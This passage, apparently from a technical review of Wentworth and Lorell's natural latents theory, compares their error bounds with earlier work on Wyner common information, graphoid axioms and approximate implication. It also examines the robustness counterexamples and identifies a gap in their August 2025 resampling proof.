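where q = (ρ − s)/(1 − s) and the noise terms N1 and N2 have correlation s. With s = 0 the noise terms are independent and Λ is the temperature. With s = ρ, q is zero and Λ has nothing to do with the readings.

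It is harder to show that no other latent does better, including discrete or oddly shaped ones. Standard optimisation methods don't apply directly, because a mixture of two mediators need not be a mediator. Sula and Gastpar replace the limit on mediation error with a penalty for each bit of it. They show that, for every penalty above a certain level, some normally distributed latent is optimal. This gives a lower bound on C_m for each penalty, and the strongest of these bounds, at a penalty of 1/s per bit, equals the value that the latent above achieves. They also show that a simpler argument from a known inequality proves only that C_W is at least I(X1;X2)/ρ, which is 1.33 bits for the thermometers, when the true value is 2.12. That inequality alone would not rule out a total redundancy error of 0.13 bits at exact mediation, although the true minimum is 0.93 bits.

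The curve is steepest near exact mediation. If the latent is allowed to leave 0.068 bits of dependence unexplained, about 6% of the information the thermometers share, the redundancy error falls from 0.463 to 0.274 bits per reading.

### A third thermometer

Someone who cares equally about both conditions will want the largest of the three errors to be as small as possible. That happens where the curve's redundancy error equals m, which gives

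s = ρ/(1 + ρ)

and an error of

½ log2[(1 + ρ)²/(1 + 2ρ)]

For the two thermometers this is 0.183 bits.

The reading of a third thermometer of the same quality in the same gas is a latent with these errors. The three readings are interchangeable, so the mediation error and both redundancy errors must be equal, and a short calculation confirms that each is 0.183 bits. By this standard, the third reading is a better natural latent than the temperature. The temperature contains detail that one reading can't settle and another would help to settle. The third thermometer's error hides much of that detail, just as random noise in a draw from the posterior hid the contribution of a single die roll.

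| Correlation ρ | Mutual information | C_W | Redundancy error per reading at exact mediation | Error when all three are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.447 | 0.189 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.792 | 0.292 | 0.085 |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 2.124 | 0.463 | 0.183 |
| 0.99 | 2.826 | 3.818 | 0.496 | 0.205 |
| 0.999 | 4.483 | 5.483 | 0.500 | 0.207 |

Better thermometers make both kinds of error larger. As ρ approaches 1, the redundancy error at exact mediation approaches half a bit, as it did for Carol's long runs of flips, and the balanced error approaches ½ log2(4/3), or 0.21 bits. If the readings were identical, either one would be an exact natural latent, with no error. For any correlation below 1, the only latents with no redundancy error carry no information about the readings.

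### How much the limit matters

Whether an error of 0.2 bits is large or small depends on how much information the observables share. At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the balanced latent has an error of 0.039 bits when the readings share only 0.068 bits, so it misses more than half of their dependence. It misses 15% at ρ = 0.9 and under 5% at ρ = 0.999. Exact mediation works poorly for weakly correlated readings, because the redundancy error for each reading is larger than their entire mutual information whenever ρ is below 0.618.

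The relative error shrinks to zero as the thermometers improve, but slowly, because mutual information grows only with the logarithm of their precision. For the balanced error to fall to 1% of the mutual information, a thermometer's typical error would have to be about four ten-millionths of the typical variation in temperature.

The curve limits how small the sum of Theorem 1's error terms can be when a single latent has to meet both conditions. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which is true whether those terms are large or small. For two natural latents of the thermometer readings, each with errors of at most ε, the theorem gives a bound of 3ε. Since ε can't be less than 0.183 bits, the bound is at least 0.55 bits. The deterministic form of redundancy doesn't help, since H(Λ|X1) is never smaller than I(Λ;X2|X1). A neater proof wouldn't help either. The three separate error terms in *Stability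 of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* also add up to at least about 0.55 bits.

Two latents can differ substantially even when both are as natural as the noise permits, and the difference can be most of what this bound allows. Suppose Alice's and Bob's models each contain a latent that is related to the two readings as a third thermometer's reading would be, and that these two latents are independent given the readings. Each latent carries 1.38 bits of information about the readings. Someone who already knows Alice's latent still learns 0.44 bits about the readings from Bob's, which is about a third of the information Bob's latent carries about them. The stochastic version of the theorem allows up to 0.55 bits.

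The curve doesn't apply when the mediator and the redund are different variables. For example, the mediator could be the temperature and the redund a cruder variable with a smaller redundancy error.

Some noisy pairs allow errors well below 0.21 bits. For the mint's noisy letters, which differ in 0.5% of pairs, Wyner's hidden bit is an exact mediator with a redundancy error of only 0.02 bits per coin. This error shrinks towards zero as mistakes become rarer, because letters with rare mistakes are close in total variation to letters that always match, and Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's continuity theorem limits how much the errors can grow when the distribution changes slightly. Two thermometers with continuous readings are not close in this sense to two that always agree, because however accurate they are, they have no chance of agreeing to every decimal place.

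Rounding can make both errors small. If the thermometers are accurate to a thousandth of a degree but display only whole degrees, they show the same number nearly every day. Either display is then an exact mediator between the two displays, with a redundancy error of about a hundredth of a bit. The discarded decimals still depend on each other, so the whole-degree number remains a poor mediator between the full readings. How natural a latent can be therefore depends on what counts as an observable. The series describes the real world as "not even approximately jointly Gaussian" and treats the Gaussian setting as a toy case.

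### Several shared quantities

Two observers of the same gas might each record many measurements instead of one. If the two lists of measurements are normally distributed, an established statistical method called *canonical correlation analysis* can replace each list with weighted sums of its entries, chosen so that each sum from one list is correlated with at most one from the other. This gives independent pairs with correlations ρ1, ρ2 and so on, and the best latent has a separate part for each pair.

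It remains to divide the mediation budget among the pairs. Sula and Gastpar proved that the best latent reduces every strongly correlated pair to the same remaining correlation s, and ignores any pair whose correlation was no higher than s to begin with. If the latent covers k pairs, s follows from

k · ½ log2[1/(1 − s²)] + (mutual information of the ignored pairs) = m

Each pair it covers contributes log2[(1 + ρi)/(1 + s)] to the total redundancy error, and the ignored pairs contribute nothing.

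For example, suppose three pairs have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and share 1.59 bits in total. The best latent covers all three pairs if the budget is below 0.20 bits, the two strongest if it is between 0.20 and 0.71 bits, and only the strongest from 0.71 bits upwards. Gastpar and Sula use the budget this way to control how many components a data analyst extracts.

*Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* promises to cover this case and calls the common correlation s a "waterline". The promised post has yet to appear there, as the only two posts linked so far are about pairs of single variables. But the core result has been available since 2019. In a comment, the author describes how to calculate the waterline, and the method is the same as Sula and Gastpar's.

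Based on this result, the series predicts that as observers move apart and the correlations between them weaken, their shared concepts "won't blur" but will lose components one at a time, in abrupt transitions. The number of components does fall in steps, but the best latent blurs each component before dropping it. In the example above, the latent's information about the weakest pair falls from 0.45 bits with no budget to 0.14 bits with a budget of 0.1 bits, and to 0.005 bits with a budget of 0.2 bits, so almost nothing is left of that component by the time it disappears.

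Outside the Gaussian case, variables can share information even when they are uncorrelated. Gastpar and Sula give an example. Let A be a fair bit and A′ a noisy copy of it, and let B and B′ be fair bits independent of everything else. Alice sees B and the exclusive-or of A and B, while Bob sees B′ and the exclusive-or of A′ and B′. Any two of these four observed bits are independent, so canonical correlation analysis finds nothing in common. Yet Alice can work out A and Bob can work out A′, which usually match. Relaxed Wyner common information detects this link because its definition doesn't rely on correlations.

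### Was the connection new?

For finite observables, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran had made most of the connection between the error trade-off and Wyner common information by 2012. The series' author writes that, as far as they can tell, "nobody has made this connection before". Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's *region of tension* contains every combination of the two redundancy errors and the mediation error that some latent can achieve, along with all worse combinations. They use the same identity and state that C_W equals the mutual information plus the smallest total redundancy error at zero mediation error, which gives one end of the trade-off curve for any finite distribution.

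Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran also cover the rest of the curve, less directly. They prove that the three errors measure surplus bits in the Gray–Wyner compression problem, which has one shared message and two private ones. The redundancy errors are the surplus bits that Alice and Bob each receive beyond the entropy of their own data, and the mediation error is the surplus in the three messages combined. Minimising the redundancy errors for a fixed mediation error m is therefore a question about the Gray–Wyner problem. Sula and Gastpar likewise describe relaxed Wyner common information as a trade-off curve within that problem. The general link follows from these two papers with a line or two of algebra.

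Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran gave the errors a second practical meaning. Suppose Alice and Bob want to agree on a string that explains the dependence between their bent coins. They can't extract any shared randomness on their own. But a helper who sees both series can send each of them a separate message of 0.21 bits per pair of coins, the redundancy error for this kind of pair. These messages let them agree on a string with 0.742 bits per pair that leaves essentially no dependence between the tosses.

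The earlier papers don't make the connection to natural latents or give an explicit curve for redundancy error. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran consider only variables with finitely many values, which excludes the Gaussian case. Sula and Gastpar calculate how much information a latent must carry, but not how much of it each observer would miss. The 2026 series derives the redundancy curve from Sula and Gastpar's formula in a short calculation, and the limits of half a bit and 0.21 bits follow from the curve.

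## Conditional independence, graphical models and error bounds

Under Theorem 1, if X1 and X2 are independent given Λ and each determines Λ', then Λ determines Λ'. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied such inferences about independence since the 1970s, and since 2018 a few have asked which ones still hold, with a bounded error, when the premises are only approximately true. Wentworth and Lorell claim this robustness for their theorems, so comparing them with the older work is the most direct test of whether their error bounds are new.

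### Reading independence from a diagram

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that never form a loop. Arrows run to each variable from its *parents*, and the joint distribution is a product in which each variable depends only on its parents:

P[Y1, ..., Yn] = Π P[Yi | parents of Yi]

For the mint's bent coins, the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 stands for P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ], which is the mediation condition.

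If we list the variables so that parents come before their children, the network implies that each variable is independent of the other earlier variables given its parents. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, refers to these statements, one for each variable, by their established name, the *recursive basis*.

Other independences follow from the recursive basis, and a procedure called *d-separation* finds all of them from the diagram. By this procedure, A and B are independent given C if C blocks every path between them. C blocks a path that passes through a member of C where two arrows do not meet head to head. C also blocks a path on which two arrows meet head to head at a variable, if neither that variable nor any of its descendants is in C. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and a clerk records whether they match. The arrows from the tosses meet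 head to head at the record, so the tosses are independent when C is empty. They are dependent given the record, because anyone who has read it can infer one toss from the other.

Philip Dawid set out general rules for conditional independence in 1979, and Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz later studied them under the name *graphoid axioms*. Here A ⊥ B means that A and B are independent:

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
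|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | A ⊥ B given C | B ⊥ A given C |
| Decomposition | A ⊥ (B, D) given C | A ⊥ B given C |
| Weak union | A ⊥ (B, D) given C | A ⊥ B given (C, D) |
| Contraction | A ⊥ B given C, and A ⊥ D given (B, C) | A ⊥ (B, D) given C |
| Intersection | A ⊥ B given (C, D), and A ⊥ D given (B, C) | A ⊥ (B, D) given C |

All the rules except intersection hold for every distribution. Symmetry is obvious, and the other three follow from the chain rule for mutual information:

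I(A;B,D|C) = I(A;B|C) + I(A;D|B,C)

The chain rule also takes care of errors. Decomposition and weak union never increase the error, and contraction adds the errors of its premises.

These rules are enough to prove the stochastic version of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, in which Λ' may be partly random. One redundancy condition is Λ' ⊥ X1 given X2, and the extra assumption is Λ' ⊥ Λ given (X1, X2). Contraction combines them into Λ' ⊥ (X1, Λ) given X2, and weak union turns this into Λ' ⊥ X1 given (X2, Λ). Together with mediation, contraction then gives X1 ⊥ (X2, Λ') given Λ, and so X1 ⊥ Λ' given Λ. The other redundancy condition and the extra assumption similarly give Λ' ⊥ X2 given (X1, Λ). Contraction combines these last two results into the theorem's conclusion, Λ' ⊥ (X1, X2) given Λ. Adding the errors from each step gives the bound with separate terms for this version. The extra assumption's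 error has a factor of 2 because the proof uses that assumption twice.

### The intersection property

Intersection holds when every combination of values has positive probability, but it can fail otherwise. If A is the latent, B and D are the two observables, and C is empty, the premises of intersection are exactly the two conditions for stochastic redundancy, and its conclusion is that the latent is independent of both observables together. So if every combination of X1 and X2 is possible, an exact redund carries no information about them. If it is also a mediator, the observables must already be independent, because conditioning on a variable independent of them can't remove dependence between them.

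Wentworth makes this argument in the comments under the December 2023 post. He and Lorell had written that a distribution with no zero probabilities can have a natural latent only if the observables are all independent, and a reader asked why. His reply uses the fact that, under exact redundancy, values of X1 and X2 that can occur together imply the same probabilities for the latent. If all pairs of values can occur together, we can change X2 while holding X1 fixed, so these probabilities can't depend on X2, and by the same argument they can't depend on X1. This proves the intersection property. Positive probabilities everywhere are sufficient but not necessary, since by the double Markov theorem it is enough that the common part of the observables is constant.

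Wentworth and Lorell add that in the approximate case, probabilities near zero do the work that zeros do in the exact case. If one chunk of gas gives an estimate of 10°C, another chunk must be very unlikely to give 20°C. But the exact argument has no approximate counterpart with a bounded error. Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, proved that for every number λ, however large, some distribution without zero probabilities has

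λ [I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B)] < I(A;B,C)

Kenig's counterexample is essentially the mint's fair coins with matching letters, made in threes instead of pairs. Each coin has its own fair toss and a letter that almost always agrees with the other two. Kenig also includes a few bits that are nearly always zero. If one letter is wrong in 0.6% of the triples, each premise has an error of 0.013 bits, while the conclusion's error is 0.98 bits. As wrong letters become rarer, the errors in the premises shrink to zero and the error in the conclusion approaches 1 bit.

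Each of these coins is an approximate natural latent over the other two, at least in the stochastic form, since all three errors are 0.013 bits. So a distribution without zeros can have an informative approximate natural latent even though it can't have an informative exact one. This is possible only because the intersection property has no error bound.

A *Markov network* has undirected links and connects two variables unless they are independent given all the others. In the standard theory, these pairwise independences imply that two parts of the network are independent given any set of nodes that separates them. This inference relies on intersection, so Kenig's result means that small errors in the pairwise independences can produce large errors in the conclusion.

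Wentworth and Lorell ran into a related problem when they tried to show that natural latents give a distribution a particular exponential form. They planned to convert their diagrams into undirected ones and apply the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which requires positive probabilities everywhere. They pointed out that this requirement excludes the interesting exact cases. Kenig's result suggests that replacing the zeros with tiny probabilities would not be enough to make the plan work.

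### Wentworth and Lorell's diagram rules

Most of Wentworth and Lorell's proofs manipulate Bayesian networks directly. They define the error of a diagram as the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P ‖ Π P[Yi | parents of Yi])

By the chain rule, this is a sum with one term for each variable, each measuring the error in one claim of the recursive basis. Kenig uses the same sum to measure how far a distribution departs from a network, so their bounds can be compared directly with Wentworth and Lorell's.

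Wentworth and Lorell express that X determines Y by drawing Y twice, as Y ← X → Y, a notation they call "slightly unusual". *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (Kenig and Suciu, 2018) states the same condition in symbols, treating "X determines Y" as the claim that Y is independent of itself given X, with error I(Y;Y|X) = H(Y|X).

The appendices of the September 2025 paper prove four rules for these diagrams.

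The *Frankenstein rule* applies when a distribution satisfies two networks and one ordering of the variables is consistent with both. We can then build a new network by taking each variable's parents from either original, and its error is at most the sum of the originals' errors. In terms of the recursive basis, this selects one claim about each variable from two lists. The new network's error is the sum of the selected claims' errors alone, so the rule's bound is often loose.

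*Factorization transfer* is the result that if a distribution Q satisfies a network exactly, and the divergence of P from Q is at most ε, then P satisfies the network to within ε. This holds because, of all distributions that satisfy the network, the closest to P is the one built from P's own conditional probabilities. Statisticians use the same fact when they fit a network to data by maximum likelihood, since the observed conditional frequencies give the best fit.

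According to the *bookkeeping rule*, if every distribution that satisfies network G1 also satisfies G2, the error of G2 is never larger than that of G1. To prove it, we build Q from P's conditional probabilities in G1. Q satisfies G1 and therefore G2, so by factorization transfer the error of G2 is at most D_KL(P‖Q), which is the error of G1.

The bookkeeping rule has a close precedent. Kenig's main theorem of 2021 is that every independence derived by d-separation holds with an error no larger than the total error of the recursive basis. For probability distributions, this is a special case of the bookkeeping rule. Let G2 order the variables with C first, then A, then B, then the rest, and include every arrow that follows this order except those from A to B. G2 requires only that A and B are independent given C, so the rule bounds I(A;B|C) by the error of G1.

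Wentworth and Lorell's rule is stronger in one respect, because it bounds the total error of all G2's claims, while Kenig's theorem handles one claim at a time. But Kenig's theorem applies more generally, to any function that obeys the basic inequalities for entropy, even if no probability distribution produces it. Kenig also gives a family of cases in which the error reaches the bound.

The *Dangly Bit Lemma* lets us add an extra copy of Y to any diagram that contains X, as a child of X. If X determines Y to within ε, the error grows by at most ε. This is because the new diagram adds only the claim that Y is independent of the other variables Z given X, and I(Y;Z|X) can't exceed H(Y|X). The proof of Theorem 1 in the earlier section also used this standard inequality.

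### Which inferences survive approximation

Kenig and Suciu were interested in databases. A programmer might discover from the data that a customer's postcode determines the city, apart from a few typing errors, and want to know what else is nearly true as a result. They call an inference an *exact implication* if the conclusion has no error whenever the premises have none. It is an *approximate implication* if some fixed number λ guarantees

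error of the conclusion ≤ λ × (sum of the errors of the premises)

An approximate implication is always exact as well. The converse holds for several large classes of inference:

| Premises | Conclusion | Factor λ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive basis of a Bayesian network | Any independence found by d-separation | 1 | Kenig, 2021 |
| Independences that mention every variable, and claims that one variable determines another | One variable determines another | 1 | Kenig and Suciu |
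| The same | A ⊥ B given C | Number of variables in A or B, whichever is smaller | Kenig, 2023 |
| Unconditional independences | A ⊥ B given C | The same | Kenig, 2023 |
| Any independences from which Shannon's inequalities prove the conclusion | Any independence | At most (2^n)! for n variables | Kenig and Suciu |

Under *Shannon's inequalities*, adding variables never reduces entropy, and conditional mutual information is never negative. Any exact implication that follows from these inequalities alone has a linear error bound, which Kenig and Suciu describe as already known. Theorem 1 concerns four variables, Λ, Λ', X1 and X2, and follows from Shannon's inequalities alone, so some linear bound had to exist. The general theorem allows a factor as large as 16!, or about 21 trillion, so it was still worth showing that the factor is 1.

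Tarik Kaced and Andrei Romashchenko found exact implications that have no linear bound at all. Kenig and Suciu adapt one of them, which we can state for two latents Λ and M and two observables. Suppose that

X1 ⊥ X2 given Λ

X1 ⊥ X2 given M

Λ ⊥ M

M ⊥ X1 given X2

Then X1 and X2 are independent. The premises closely resemble the conditions on natural latents. Λ and M are both mediators, they are unrelated to each other, and M satisfies one of the two conditions for stochastic redundancy.

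Kenig and Suciu give a family of distributions for which the first three premises hold exactly. The error in the last premise is roughly proportional to ε², and the error in the conclusion to ε. With ε = 0.01, the last premise is off by 0.00029 bits and the conclusion by 0.0098 bits, 34 times as much. With ε = 0.001, the ratio is about ten times larger, so no fixed λ works.

Suciu (2024), in *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems*, summarises the finding by saying that the tiniest violation of a premise may cause an arbitrarily large violation of the conclusion. In this example only the ratio is unlimited, and the error in the conclusion still disappears as the premises become exact. Kenig and Suciu prove a weaker guarantee that covers such cases:

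error of the conclusion ≤ λ × (sum of the errors of the premises) + δ × (joint entropy of all the variables)

We can choose δ as small as we like, but a smaller δ requires a larger λ. The guarantee requires the exact implication to hold for limits of entropies as well as for the entropies of actual distributions. Kaced and Romashchenko found an implication that holds for actual distributions but not for these limits.

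Wentworth and Lorell therefore had good reason to check that their theorems still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately satisfied. An exact theorem about mediators and redunds could have been true without having a useful error bound.

### Theorem 1 as a special case

Kenig's theorem of 2021 implies Theorem 1, with exactly the same error bound. To see this, we can treat Λ' as two variables that always happen to be equal and draw the network

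Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'

The only path between the two copies of Λ' runs through Λ, so the copies are independent given Λ by d-separation. A variable is independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ determines Λ'.

We use the recursive basis to bound the errors. It includes the independence of X1 and X2 given Λ, whose error is I(X1;X2|Λ). It also includes the independence of each copy of Λ' from the earlier variables given its parent. The errors for the two copies are at most H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2). Since the factor is 1, H(Λ'|Λ) is at most the sum of the three errors, which is the bound in Theorem 1.

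Kenig's theorem allows two of the variables to be equal. The conclusion also follows from the same diagram by Wentworth and Lorell's rules, using the Dangly Bit Lemma to attach the two copies and then the bookkeeping rule.

The 2018 theorem on determination doesn't apply quite so directly, because it requires each independence among the premises to mention every variable, and the mediation condition leaves out Λ'. But we can add Λ' to X1 at a small cost:

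I(X1,Λ';X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1)

The independence on the left now involves all four variables. Together with the premise that X2 determines Λ', it implies that Λ determines Λ'. The factor is again 1, so the error in the conclusion is at most I(X1,Λ';X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X2). Substituting the inequality above gives the bound in Theorem 1.

None of the three coefficients can be smaller without further assumptions. If Λ is constant and X1, X2 and Λ' are the same random letter, A or B with equal probability, then H(Λ'|Λ) is 1 bit and the mediation error is the only other nonzero term. If we also make X1 constant, the mediation error becomes zero and H(Λ'|X1) becomes 1 bit. Swapping X1 and X2 in this second example covers the third coefficient.

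The error bound itself therefore predates natural latents. Kenig's theorem bounds the same quantity just as tightly and appeared two years before Wentworth and Lorell introduced them.

### Earlier forms of the inequality

The two-observable bound also follows from a simpler inequality:

H(Z) ≤ H(Z|X) + H(Z|Y) + I(X;Y)

If Alice can nearly work out Z from X, and Bob can nearly work it out from Y, then Z can't contain much more information than X and Y share. The inequality remains true when we condition every term on a further variable. Conditioning on Λ, and writing Λ' for Z and X1 and X2 for X and Y, gives

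H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|X1,Λ) + H(Λ'|X2,Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

This is slightly stronger than Theorem 1, because conditioning on Λ as well can only reduce the two redundancy errors.

*Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (2025) contains both forms and calls the unconditional one "well-known". It also gives the difference between the two sides, which for the conditional form is

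I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ') + H(Λ'|X1,X2,Λ)

Neither term can be negative, which proves the inequality in one line. The paper dates from December 2025, three months after Wentworth and Lorell's, so it can't establish priority. But it describes the inequality as well known, which suggests that the result is older. It contains the earliest explicit statement found so far. A likely place to find an older one is the work of Daniel Hammer, Andrei Romashchenko, Alexander Shen and Nikolai Vereshchagin, who compared inequalities for entropy with inequalities for Kolmogorov complexity around 2000.

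There is also indirect evidence from 2009. Kenig and Suciu quote an inequality from that year to show that some approximate implications need a factor of at least 3:

H(Z) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;E) + 3H(Z|A) + 2H(Z|B)

It looks arbitrary, but we can obtain it from four uses of the simpler inequality:

H(Z|C) ≤ I(A;B|C) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B)

H(Z|D) ≤ I(A;B|D) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B)

H(Z|E) ≤ I(C;D|E) + H(Z|C) + H(Z|D)

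H(Z) ≤ I(A;E) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|E)

The first three lines are Theorem 1 with different letters. When there are no errors, Z is a redund over A and B, so the mediators C and D each determine it. E mediates between C and D, so it determines Z too. Since A also determines Z but is independent of E, Z must be constant. Substituting each line into the next gives the coefficients 3 and 2, and Kenig and Suciu report that neither can be smaller. The 2009 proof may have taken another route, but the people who found this inequality very likely knew these steps.

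The information-theoretic post on LessWrong also mentions a version of Theorem 1 for Kolmogorov complexity. This version doesn't need its own proof either. *On essentially conditional information inequalities* (2011) explains that every linear inequality for entropy has a counterpart for Kolmogorov complexity, and vice versa.

Romashchenko also worked on whether an approximate stochastic natural latent always leads to a deterministic one, the problem that Wentworth and Lorell tried to solve in August 2025. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) includes the result that if each pair of three random variables is independent given the third, then a fourth variable exists that is a function of each of the three, and all three are independent given it. If the three variables are X1, X2 and Λ, this is the exact version of the step from stochastic to deterministic natural latents.

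Romashchenko proved an approximate version for individual strings. If the three conditional dependences between the strings are close to zero, there is a string that is easy to compute from each of the three and explains nearly all their dependence. But according to the 2011 paper, neither the result for random variables nor the one for strings appears to follow from the other. The correspondence between linear inequalities does not apply, because the claim that a suitable string exists is not a linear inequality. The theorem therefore leaves the approximate question for entropy open.

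Wentworth and Lorell have a fair reply to most of this. A theorem with a one-line proof can still be new if nobody had thought to ask the question, and readers can't learn from a general theorem which of its many special cases matter. Kenig's papers are about databases and networks learned from data. They don't single out the case with a mediator on one side and a redund on the other, or suggest that the two might come from different people's models of the same world. Yu and Tan use the exact case, but only as a step in checking an example. Wentworth and Lorell made it their central theorem and used it to ask what one person can know about another's concepts before seeing them.

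## Where the approximation guarantees weaken or fail

Theorem 1 assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. If their latents only roughly satisfy mediation and redundancy under those predictions, the resulting error in the conclusion is also small. But two people who learn about the world separately will rarely agree on every probability, and Theorem 1 doesn't establish whether a natural latent stays natural when the distribution changes slightly.

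Wentworth and Lorell answered it in 2024 with a counterexample, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

### A channel that may be broken

A channel takes a string of a million random bits, X1, and outputs a string of the same length, X2. X2 is a copy of X1 if the channel works and an independent random string if it is broken. When the channel is certain to work, X1 is an exact natural latent, because either string determines it and the strings are independent given X1. When the channel is certain to be broken, a constant is an exact natural latent, because the strings are already independent.

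Now mix in a little doubt. Alice believes that the channel works, but gives a probability of 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion, to its being broken. Bob believes that it is broken and gives the same tiny probability to its working. For Alice, X1 is still very nearly natural. Its only error is

H(X1|X2) ≈ 2^−50 × 1,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10^−10 bits

Bob's constant leaves about the same amount of dependence unexplained.

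The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. Alice considers any given pair of matching strings 2^50 times as likely as Bob does, and she expects almost all pairs to match. For strings that differ, the ratio is reversed.

We can make the gap as large as we like. If the doubt is 2^−k and the channel carries 2^(k/2) bits, the divergence is about k bits and the errors are about 2^(−k/2), but the latents differ by 2^(k/2) bits. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that no bound of the kind they wanted, in terms of the divergence between the two distributions, can hold.

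The counterexample works only because Alice's latent is slightly inexact. If a latent is exactly natural under Alice's distribution P, and Bob's distribution is Q, factorization transfer limits its mediation error and both stochastic redundancy errors under Q to D(Q‖P), which is 50 bits here. Alice's latent is inexact by a billionth of a bit, and its redundancy error under Q is nearly a million bits.

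### Possible remedies

Wentworth and Lorell suggest using another measure of closeness, since Alice's and Bob's predictions are very different by ordinary standards. Their total variation distance is almost 1, and a single look at the two strings would almost certainly settle their disagreement. But Wentworth and Lorell are reluctant to give up Kullback–Leibler divergence, because they hope to connect the theory with thermodynamics. Switching to total variation wouldn't remove the problem either. If Bob raises the probability that the channel works from zero to one in a thousand, his distribution moves by only 0.001 in total variation, but the constant's mediation error rises from zero to about 1,000 bits. This is consistent with Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's continuity theorem, whose bound grows with the length of the strings.

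Another remedy is to require that a latent remain natural after small updates. Suppose Alice and Bob each draw a new first string from its distribution given the second, and a new second string from its distribution given the first, and use the pair as a latent. Alice's new latent almost always contains X1, while Bob's is almost always noise. They still disagree about how likely each value of the latent is, but they agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any given value implies about the channel's strings. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general version, with a bound proportional to the number of observables.

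A follow-up from August 2024, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, shows that if a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of distributions, and remains so when the mixture's weights change, it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture.

The channel has a latent that nearly achieves this. Let Λ be the shared string if X1 and X2 match, and the word "mismatch" if they don't. The table gives each latent's largest error, in bits, under the deterministic form of redundancy.

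| Latent | Certainly works | Alice | Even odds | Bob | Certainly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 9 × 10^−10 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Constant | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 9 × 10^−10 | 0 |
| Shared string or "mismatch" | 0 | 5 × 10^−14 | 1 | 5 × 10^−14 | almost 0 |

Alice and Bob could therefore both use this latent, and it would be more natural for each of them than their original one. The counterexample proves that two approximately natural latents can differ enormously when the distributions differ, but not that Alice and Bob lack a natural latent in common. One commenter suggested that realistic observers would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis about the channel, which is close to what this latent does.

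Other readers doubted that the behaviour was a defect. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so a few bits of evidence may reasonably change which latents are natural. Wentworth and Lorell's last suggestion avoids comparing distributions by assuming that the environment has one true distribution and that both people look for latents that are approximately natural under it.

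### The stochastic form and the $500 question

The September 2025 theorem covers only the deterministic form of redundancy, even when Alice and Bob agree on every probability. The exact bias of Carol's coin and the exact temperature of a gas do not satisfy that form, but they can come much closer to satisfying the stochastic form.

Rounding often closes the gap at a modest cost. With two runs of 500 flips, the exact bias has stochastic errors that total about 1 bit. The interval containing the bias, out of ten equal intervals, has deterministic errors that total about 1.5 bits. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a bargain of this sort is always available, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. In terms of total errors, the claim is that for any latent Λ over X1 and X2 there is a latent Γ with

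H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) + I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ C [I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)]

where C is one constant for all distributions, however many values the observables can take. The bounty asked for a bound on each error separately. If every error of Λ was at most ε, they hoped to keep every error of Γ below about 2ε or 3ε.

### The proof of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof four months later. They first replaced Λ with a new latent Λ', drawn from the distribution of Λ given X2. Since Λ' depends on the observables only through X2, one redundancy error is zero. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2025) claimed that the other is at most 9ε if both original errors were at most ε. They then chose a latent whose errors could not all be reduced at once, and merged any of its values that implied the same probabilities for one of the observables.

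The argument for 9ε started by shrinking the errors. If a latent is blank most of the time and equals Λ otherwise, all its errors shrink in proportion, so it seemed enough to prove the claim for tiny errors. The argument then used the claim that, for tiny errors, the divergence is about twice the squared *Hellinger distance*, an ordinary geometric distance between the square roots of the probabilities. Such distances obey the triangle inequality, so three steps of length √(ε/2) give a total of at most 3√(ε/2), which converts back to a divergence of 9ε.

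But blanking out the latent shrinks the divergence and the squared Hellinger distance by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Small total errors therefore don't justify replacing the divergence with the squared Hellinger distance.

An example with a rare event shows the gap. Suppose the mint gilds both coins in one pair per trillion and mistakenly gilds only the second coin in another pair per trillion. Let X1 and X2 record whether the first and second coins are gilded, and let Λ be X1. Λ is an exact mediator and a function of X1, so its only error is H(X1|X2). The second coin is gilded in two pairs per trillion, and seeing that it is gilded leaves one bit of uncertainty about the first, so the error is two trillionths of a bit.

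Now draw Λ' from the distribution of X1 given X2. If the second coin is plain, so is Λ', and if it is gilded, Λ' is gilded or plain with equal probability. Suppose only the second coin is gilded and Λ' comes up gilded. That result has probability one half given the second coin, but about one in two trillion given only the plain first coin, a difference of 40 bits. The new redundancy error is about 20 trillionths of a bit, ten times the original. As gilding becomes rarer, the ratio of the new error to the original grows without limit.

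The ratio grows so slowly that a numerical search could easily miss the problem. johnswentworth and Lorell's search suggested a factor of at most about eight, and in this example the ratio exceeds that only when gilding is rarer than one in three billion pairs. Drawing Λ' from X1 instead would work here, but both choices fail in an example that also includes the mirror image of these coins.

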